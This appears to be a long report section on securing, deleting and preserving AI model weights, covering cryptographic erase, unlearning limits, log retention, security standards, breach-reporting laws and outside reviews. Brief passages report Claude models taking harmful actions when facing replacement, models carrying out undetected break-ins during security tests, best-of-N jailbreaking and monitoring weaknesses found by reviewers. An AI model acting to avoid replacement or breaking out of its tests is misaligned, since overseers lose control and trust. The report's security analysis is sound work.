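| Destroy | Someone melts, burns or disintegrates the device | A state-of-the-art laboratory |

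Overwriting can miss data on flash memory, which has spare cells that ordinary commands don't reach. Some organisations used to overwrite a disk up to 39 times, but NIST advises against repeated passes because they add very little protection. NIST also warns that shooting a hole through a drive may leave readable pieces.

If the data is encrypted, the organisation can destroy the key instead of overwriting the data. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. Overwriting a 2-terabyte weight file at 200 megabytes per second takes almost three hours, whereas destroying its key takes a fraction of a second. On rented cloud storage, cryptographic erase may be the only practical way to purge data, because the customer can't access the physical disks.

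This method suits weights particularly well because it also works on forgotten backups. Unlike any other kind of deletion, it works even on a stolen copy, provided that the thief took only the encrypted file and never obtained the key.

Cryptographic erase has two main conditions. The system must encrypt the data before first saving it, since an earlier unencrypted version might survive on the disk. The organisation must also destroy every copy of the key, including backups and copies held in escrow. A developer should give each checkpoint its own key, so it can delete one checkpoint without losing the others.

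In *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the data-erasure company Blancco, Connolly writes that the final version of NIST's guidance separates verification, which confirms that the deletion process finished, from validation, which confirms that it worked. Neither check can rule out another copy elsewhere. NIST's draft assumes that an organisation knows where its sensitive data is, and says that an organisation that doesn't will probably lose control of some of it.

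### Checkpoint inventories

A developer can track copies of its model weights more easily than a hospital can track copies of its records, because few files are as big as a set of weights and a regular scan of the company's storage should find most forgotten copies. The program that saves each checkpoint can also record its label, its hash, the location of every copy and a deletion date in an inventory. In May 2025, Anthropic listed restricted storage locations and secure destruction of storage media among its protections.

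Deletion dates matter because a single training run can produce thousands of checkpoints. A 100-day run that saves one every hour produces 2,400, many of them worth stealing. If the developer deletes hourly checkpoints after three days but keeps one from every tenth day, only ten remain in the long term.

Researchers may need those ten checkpoints to reproduce a result or to find out when a model acquired a harmful behaviour. The developer can also restart training from a checkpoint saved before a problem arose. If it learns that poisoned documents entered the training data on day 37, it can go back to the checkpoint from day 30. It has to repeat seven more days of training than if it had kept every checkpoint, which is expensive but probably worth it to avoid guarding 2,390 extra files.

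Automatic deletion can also destroy evidence, such as the checkpoints from a run that an engineer tampered with. The inventory therefore needs a way to suspend deletion during an investigation, as a legal hold does, and nobody should be able to bring a deletion date forward without another person's approval.

### Keeping retired models

The case for preservation is stronger for finished models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The company gave four reasons. Researchers can still learn from old models, and some users are attached to them. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and the company hopes that making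 retirement less final will reduce this. Models might also have morally relevant preferences about being replaced, which the company called the most speculative reason.

Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them and keeps the transcripts. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available after its retirement as an exception, but The Decoder reported that the company had made no similar commitment for later models.

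Preserving weights costs much less than running them. Twenty retired models of 2 terabytes each take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Securing the weights costs more than storing them, and old models still need securing because a thief can use them without the filters their developer ran alongside them. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights doesn't cover ordinary checkpoints, so the company can delete those.

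Offline encrypted storage meets most of the needs of both those who want to keep a retired model's weights and those who want to delete them for security. A retired model has no customers, so the developer can disconnect its weights from every network and keep the drives in a vault. An attacker then has to get into the building to take the drives, and also needs the key to read them.

The main danger is accidentally deleting the model by losing the key. Spare copies of the key reduce that risk but make theft more likely. A developer can avoid much of this trade-off with secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that, for example, any three of five can rebuild it. The table assumes that over ten years each key or piece has a 10 percent chance of being lost and a 1 percent chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent.

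| Arrangement | Nobody can open the file | A thief can open the file |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 10% | 1% |
| Two full copies of the key | 1% | 2% |
| Five pieces, any three needed | 0.9% | 0.001% |

The percentages are invented, and the real risks wouldn't be independent if all five pieces were stored in one building or their holders reported to one manager. But splitting the key is clearly better than copying it. The developer also has to preserve the software that runs the model, or the weights may be unusable by the time anyone wants them.

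Offline storage works less well for a model that researchers use every week, because each experiment puts the weights back on a working server, with the usual risks. Offline storage also doesn't settle what happens to the weights if the developer goes bankrupt. thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggested that the company could arrange for someone else to take over the weights of any model that isn't yet safe to release. The new custodian would need equally good security, which few organisations have.

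An encrypted vault also can't satisfy a duty to delete. As long as the developer can rebuild the key, it still has the model and any personal data the model has learned.

### Personal data inside the weights

Deleting a training record doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose that a clinic predicts how long patients will stay by taking the average of past stays. Four patients stayed for 2, 3, 4 and 11 days, so the weight is 5. The fourth patient asks the clinic to delete her record, and it does. The weight is still 5, and anybody with the other three records can calculate what she wanted removed:

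4 × 5 − (2 + 3 + 4) = 11

If the clinic retrains the model on the three remaining records, the weight becomes 3 and her influence is gone.

A large language model learns from so many records that most affect it only slightly. However, it can memorise some passages, especially those that appear often in its training data, and repeat them word for word.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, considered whether such a model contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that regulators have to decide case by case. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if it passes two tests for every person in its training data:

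the likelihood of extracting the person's data from the model itself is insignificant

the likelihood of obtaining it through questions, deliberately or not, is insignificant

Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the possibility of "unintended (re)use or disclosure of the model". The EDPB accepts that regulators might reach different conclusions about a published model and one that only employees can access. This gives developers a legal reason to protect their weights. A filter that stops a chatbot from repeating addresses does not stop someone who has stolen the weight file from extracting them, so a developer with poor security has a weaker claim that its model is anonymous.

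The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation in July, have since developed the idea that anonymity depends on who holds the data. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that one dataset could be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. If regulators apply this to weights, the same model might be anonymous for a company that runs it in a sealed system but not for the developer, which can examine the file directly. The draft would also replace the 2014 guidance on which the opinion partly relied, so the tests for models may change.

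### Orders to delete a model

Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators can order a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, as long as the order is proportionate. They can consider whether retraining would fix the problem. But if the developer proves that the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. The developer could then keep using the unlawfully trained model, which gives it a strong incentive to claim anonymity, though the EDPB says that merely asserting it isn't enough.

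US regulators have made companies delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case accusing Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of misleading customers about its use of face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models it had built with customers' photos, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that the agency said the company had collected from children without their parents' permission.

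Such an order removes everything a model learned, whether lawfully or not, so nobody has to isolate one person's data. These companies could bear that loss, but a frontier developer might lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and regulators would probably hesitate to call that proportionate. The developer would also have to find every backup, compressed version and fine-tuned descendant. An inventory of each model's ancestry makes this feasible inside the company, but no order can retrieve copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

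### What unlearning can show

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. Most methods for language models adjust the weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. The result is hard to verify, because a model that doesn't repeat a patient's address may still contain it and only be less likely to output it.

Experiments in 2024 suggested that unlearning methods often suppress knowledge without removing it from a model's weights. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the treated models still had 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, the figure rose to 83 percent, because the methods had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change. A thief might round the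 weights anyway, because a smaller file is faster to transfer.

Jakub Łucki and colleagues used a leading method to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, then recovered most of it by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. Newer methods may resist this better, but a failed attempt to recover the knowledge is evidence only about the attacks the testers tried. By contrast, someone who destroys an encryption key can estimate how much work it would take to break the encryption.

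The EDPB's opinion accordingly gives unlearning a modest role. It suggests that developers let people report personal data that a model repeats, so that the developers can reproduce the problem and assess ways to remove the data. It lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" as possible ways to reduce the harm to people, not as proof of erasure. Such techniques are still much better than nothing for a patient whose address keeps appearing in a chatbot's answers. If the weights might be stolen, removing personal data before training is safer.

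### How long to keep customers' conversations

AI developers also store their customers' conversations with the models. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, Anthropic didn't store some business customers' conversations. On June 9, 2026, it ended this arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

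The company's main reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. A second reason, described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, is that criminals with a customer's stolen key can use the model to attack that customer. Anthropic caught several such attacks only by looking at many requests over time.

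Keeping requests for 30 days instead of one can make an attack take much longer. Suppose that an attacker needs 300 attempts, and the monitoring system raises an alarm when its stored logs contain 100 similar requests. If the system deletes requests after a day, he can send 99 a day without triggering it and finish on the fourth day. If it keeps them for 30 days, he can send only 99 in any 30-day period, so he needs about three months. A patient attacker can still succeed, and one with several accounts can go faster unless the system links them.

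Stored conversations are sensitive, and by default Anthropic's staff can't read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires the company to keep them.

Many customers still objected, particularly in regulated industries. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own clients and rewrite contracts. Some customers also work under rules about who may see legal advice or drug safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to do any human review. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the conversations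 in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated system looks for misuse over a rolling period and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presented the change as a retreat under pressure from businesses and noted that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. The headline goes too far, because 30-day retention was still the default in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers could use the Fable models without retention for internal work until the new system was ready for them.

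The compromise should work well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key, because the customer's staff want to catch the thief. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model, since the people who receive the warnings may be the people responsible. Anthropic can limit this problem by choosing carefully which customers qualify. An attack spread across several companies' accounts may also be harder to recognise if each company holds only its own part of the record.

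Thirty days is too short a retention period for records of a developer's own activity. The letter from the Office of Rep. Casar noted that one of the break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests went undetected for roughly three months. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone before anyone detected the break-in.

Records of who requested access to the weights are the easiest to keep. Thirty requests a day for six years make about 66,000 entries, which at a kilobyte each take up less space than a short video. They contain little information about anyone except the staff involved. A developer should keep these records for years after it deletes the weights, because a stolen copy might go undetected for that long.

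## Certifications, security standards and laws as proof of protection

If a developer keeps its access records for years, an auditor can use them to check whether a second person approved each request for the weights. Customers, regulators and the public can't inspect the company themselves, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a certificate, a published list of controls or a law that binds the company. Brundage (2026), writing with researchers from more than two dozen organisations, argues that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

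Most of this evidence bears on a fairly weak claim:

the organisation carries out every control on a certain list

A customer or a government usually cares about a stronger one:

an attacker with certain skills, money and access would fail

Complying with a standard stops an attacker only if the required controls cover every route the attacker could take and each control is strong enough. A hospital could meet every requirement of the HIPAA Security Rule and still lose its records to a foreign intelligence service. An organisation can also break a rule without becoming less safe. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the deadline in its own safety policy. An auditor would have had to record a failure, but the delay probably did more good than harm because staff used the extra time to improve the tests.

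### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors test

SOC 2 is an American scheme in which an accountancy firm examines how a company protects its customers' data. The company describes its own system and chooses the controls it will use to meet a set of general criteria. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether those controls were suitably designed on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

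To get ISO 27001 certification, a company lists in writing which of the standard's controls apply to it and justifies leaving out the others. The auditors focus on whether its risk management works. A certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return each year for a smaller check.

Under both schemes, the company decides which systems the audit covers, so a certificate for a developer's customer service platform may not cover the servers where it trains its models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off its contractors' conversations for eleven months, and scope would have mattered there too. An auditor who only confirmed that the filters existed would have passed them. Testing them on the contractors' platform could have revealed the fault at any time in those months, but only if the audit included that platform.

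Auditors also work from samples. Suppose an AI laboratory receives 30 requests for weights from people each day, or about 11,000 a year, and an auditor checks whether a second person approved 25 of them.

| Requests without proper approval | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 93% |
| 1 percent | 22% |
| A single request | 0.2% |

The audit would probably expose a laboratory that routinely skips approvals, but would almost certainly miss a single improper request. A hospital can accept such a miss more easily than an AI developer, which could lose a whole model through one request.

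### Whether certified organisations have fewer breaches

Researchers can't easily measure how well HIPAA works, because nearly every American hospital has to follow it and there is no good comparison group. The effect of voluntary certificates is also hard to measure, because companies that seek one may have cared more about security to begin with, or may be larger and so attract more attackers. They may also notice more of their own breaches, which would make them look less secure.

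In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson compared US hospitals that had attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic records, which included a review of security risks, with similar hospitals that hadn't. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but didn't continue to improve the following year. Accidental breaches by their staff rose in the short term and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

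The last result is discouraging for AI developers because insiders who want to steal a model are among the attackers they most need to stop. But the hospitals assessed themselves, and an independent audit might be more reliable.

Certification doesn't always mean that records are well protected. In September 2013, assessors certified the American retailer Target under the payment card industry's security standard. Within three months, thieves had used a refrigeration contractor's password to get in and had taken the details of about 40 million cards. The theft shows that a recent certificate is weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker. It doesn't show that the standard is useless, because nobody can count the thefts it prevented. An audit probably makes careless mistakes less common, which helps most against the amateurs and opportunists at RAND's two lowest levels of attacker.

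### Anthropic's ten controls

Published control lists offer more direct evidence on which record-protection practices transfer to weights. Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports list the same ten controls. The company has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 (a management standard for AI systems), and to extend these standards to cover the particular risks to weights. The table sorts the ten controls by how much they differ from what a bank or hospital might already do.

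| Kind of control | Controls on the list | Would it suit a hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice | Approved software only, hardware security keys, approved devices only, hourly logins for powerful accounts, divided networks, central monitoring, refusal of requests from unapproved networks | Yes |
| Ordinary tools aimed at weights | A second person's approval for access, limits on where anyone can store the file | Partly, because waiting for approval could delay urgent care |
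| Practice that depends on the size of weights | Egress bandwidth limits | Barely, because records are small |

Seven of the ten measures would be ordinary at a bank. They mostly protect the laptops, accounts and networks around the weights, which face much the same attacks whatever the organisation is guarding. Malware, for example, works the same way on an engineer's laptop as on a nurse's. Only the bandwidth limit, which Anthropic also singled out, relies on a property of the weights that records lack.

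The list is good evidence that one developer found these practices worth adopting, but weaker evidence that they work. It is also incomplete, since none of the ten practices is designed to detect changes to the weights themselves. The list also omits decoys, although Anthropic's October 2024 plans included planting fake model weights on its systems. Decoys should suit weights well because hardly anyone has a good reason to look for a weight file, so opening a fake one would be suspicious.

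A list of control names doesn't show how strong each control is. The ten listed controls were the same in February and August 2026, so an auditor who only checked them off would have recorded no improvement, even though Anthropic had strengthened its security in between. Anthropic says it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy starting in early April. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

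Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy defined each security level partly by a fixed list of required controls. Anthropic came to consider these lists "overly rigid" and moved away from them, but kept the levels and their general aims. The company can now replace a weak control quickly, but an auditor has less to check.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 is the most detailed attempt to adapt record-protection controls to weights. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, so it keeps the text of those controls, adds guidance and fills in details that NIST leaves to each organisation. For example, one NIST control covers pairs of interlocking doors, which stop a stranger from following an employee into a building, but lets each organisation decide where to install them. The draft specifies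 every entrance to and exit from an area that may hold protected information.

The draft has 43 controls from 10 of NIST's 20 families. Nearly half come from the two families that deal with communications and the supply chain. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so its lack of controls from the audit family doesn't mean that logs are unimportant for weights. Developers would have to take most other controls from existing high-security standards.

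Some practices for protecting sensitive records apply to model weights almost unchanged. For 10 of the 43 controls, the draft mostly refers developers to NIST's existing guidance on supply chains, which includes keeping an inventory of suppliers and checking for counterfeit parts. A tampered chip is dangerous whether it processes patient files or weights. The draft also borrows a National Security Agency rule that calls for two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

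It adapts other controls more heavily. It classes poisoned training data as malicious code, so the rules for virus scanning also apply to text. Developers must keep samples of any poisoned data they catch and record which version of the scanner checked each piece of data, so they can rescan old data when detection improves. Cables from the systems that hold weights need hardened, alarmed conduits outside the secure area even if the traffic is encrypted, whereas US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence require this only for unencrypted traffic.

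The largest additions concern the chips that run models. Each chip has to keep its memory closed to the host computer, even if an attacker controls that computer, and run only signed code. It also has to prevent "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to get the weights out. The chips on sale in March 2026 didn't meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on the host's main processor to help isolate their memory, and chipmakers still didn't design against physical attacks, as RAND had found in 2024. Developers have to ask for these features before a chipmaker finishes its design, so a developer that asks only when it needs them will wait several more years.

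Unlike most control lists, the draft clearly states an assumption behind its bandwidth limit, which works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A developer whose weights aren't much larger has to find another control.

Private companies may need government help to close several security gaps. They can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can. Unless they work for the government, they normally can't buy the encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for classified traffic, or use the Pentagon's programme of trusted chip factories. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes closing such gaps with a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

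Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify that a building meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably gives outsiders very little assurance, because the certifier works for the company that needs the building to open.

Even full compliance would not prove that a developer could stop the most capable states. The draft describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" their top-priority operations. One of its 43 controls requires a direct test of this, in which the developer tries at regular intervals to get data out of its own systems. Each developer decides how often.

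### NIST's own overlays

NIST is writing overlays for AI systems too, but has made less progress. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and plans five overlays, including one for AI developers. The newest document listed in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a January 2026 annotated outline for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI. The project's name changed in October, after a presidential order required federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

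The January outline from NIST (2026) is written for organisations that already have the controls for systems rated moderate. That may be sensible for a hospital that uses AI to predict how long patients will stay. But weights that could help someone make a biological weapon would rate high under FIPS 199, so an overlay for frontier developers should start from the high baseline.

The overlays will also be optional for private companies. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them, so two developers could both claim to use the overlays yet share hardly any controls.

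### Which attackers developers say they can stop

A developer can make a stronger claim by naming the attackers it expects to stop, as Anthropic does for its ASL-3 models. It excludes sophisticated insiders, state programmes that target the company, and about ten other groups with state-level resources, and it aims to stop most other attackers.

Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers shortly before it had to meet that standard. Its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, it changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called the revision minor, and later that month it announced that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place. The change made the standard easier to meet without making the weights safer, so anyone comparing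 a company's claims over time also has to check the definitions.

In August 2026, Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states exploiting newly discovered software flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company expects this to get harder because it keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies, and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Anthropic can't know its rivals' defences in detail, but it had little to gain from admitting its own weakness. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise states that the best current practices at frontier developers don't reach SL5. Unless developers change course, the task force expects AI to automate much AI research before anyone reaches that level.

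OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published targets that are harder to compare. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommends RAND security levels for models with particular abilities, rising to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists types of security control for models with "High" capability, including regular checks by outside auditors. Both describe the security a future model would need rather than the attackers the company could already stop. Anthropic's statement is easier to criticise because it is more specific, and other developers should copy it.

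### Whom to warn after a theft

Laws can require an organisation to report a breach whether or not it followed its own rules. HIPAA's notification rule is mainly meant to help patients. A hospital that loses unencrypted records must tell each affected person without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also tell the government, and local media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state. Patients can then watch for fraudulent bills or protect their accounts.

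If somebody steals a model, the developer has no equivalent list of people to notify. The thief could use it to harm anyone, and most people could do nothing useful with a notice. Reporting the theft can still help biosecurity officials, and it lets other developers fix the same weakness and cloud companies look for the stolen model on machines they rent out.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised "modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. Developers must describe their protections and follow that description, so a developer with modest defences can comply by describing them accurately. The framework isn't especially hard to write. METR (2025) published an example for a hypothetical developer, with placeholders, based mainly on the European Union's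 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

Under SB 53's reporting rule, unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or modification, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft would not have to report it under this provision until somebody was hurt, and by then officials would have lost most of the time they needed to respond.

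Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law without that condition in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The law would make any theft of a covered model's weights, or any deliberate and malicious change to them, reportable. The EU's Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code goes further than SB 53 by asking developers to name the attackers, including insiders, that their security should stop.

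| Rule | What a developer or hospital must report | Deadline after discovery | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Breach of unencrypted patient records | 60 days | Patients, the government and sometimes the media |
| SB 53 | Theft or alteration of weights that causes death or injury, among other incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | California's emergency services office, or another public authority in the urgent case |
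| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |
| Anthropic's proposal | Any theft or malicious alteration of a covered model's weights | 15 days | A federal agency |

The EU's shorter reporting deadline seems better for cases of weight theft. A thief with suitable chips could start using a model on the day the copy finishes, and a developer can report the theft before knowing how the weights were taken.

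Tampering is closer to the case that HIPAA was written for, because the developer does know whom to warn. If somebody planted a backdoor in a model, customers who were warned could stop using it and check its past work. But under these AI rules, reports go to officials, so customers might hear nothing unless their contracts require notice. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and Anthropic's proposal would do the same. Secrecy makes sense until a weakness is fixed, but it shouldn't keep customers from learning that their copy of a model is unsafe.

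A theft of weights may occasionally harm individuals too. If a model has memorised personal data, the theft could count as a personal data breach under the GDPR. The developer would then normally have 72 hours to tell a regulator, and might also have to tell the people affected. It would struggle to reach them all, because nobody can fully list the people whose details a model has memorised.

### Outside reviewers and withheld evidence

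The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, relies more on auditors. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. The first auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should test, and much will depend on each company's contract with its auditor.

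METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside reviewer's access can affect the findings. The reviews cover how AI models behave, not the theft of weights, but a security auditor would also have to deal with evidence that the company can't safely publish.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, which includes material missing from the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

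The withheld examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report could have reached the same verdict while trusting the safeguards too much. That mistake would matter more with the next model, because the reassuring verdict depended mainly on the current model's limited abilities, and the next model would be more capable. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

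Giving reviewers wider access doesn't necessarily give the public more to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The company can still remove confidential details. It redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR published its main conclusions and described, as far as it could, what was missing.

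A reviewer who can publish disagreement is useful even if readers can't see all the evidence. METR's access still produced findings that Anthropic had not reached alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

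Readers also need to know who chose the reviewer. Since April 2026, Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers has needed approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic's proposed law addresses "evaluator shopping", in which a company hires the least demanding evaluator. Government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The proposal would also require evaluators to protect their own systems, because an evaluator with privileged access is another target for attackers.

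Unlike these reviews, a penetration test has a hired team try to break in, which comes closer to testing whether a thief would fail. Anthropic's proposal would require regular tests covering weights, training systems and insiders, and require developers to tell the government what kinds of weakness the testers found and how far repairs had progressed. If ten professionals fail after several months, a criminal group of similar size would probably fail too. Their failure is much weaker evidence that an intelligence service with a thousand specialists would fail, and it becomes less informative as AI improves attackers' tools. A developer that cites such a test should publish its date and the testers' budget, time and starting access. These details would probably help a thief much less than knowing the size of the bandwidth cap.
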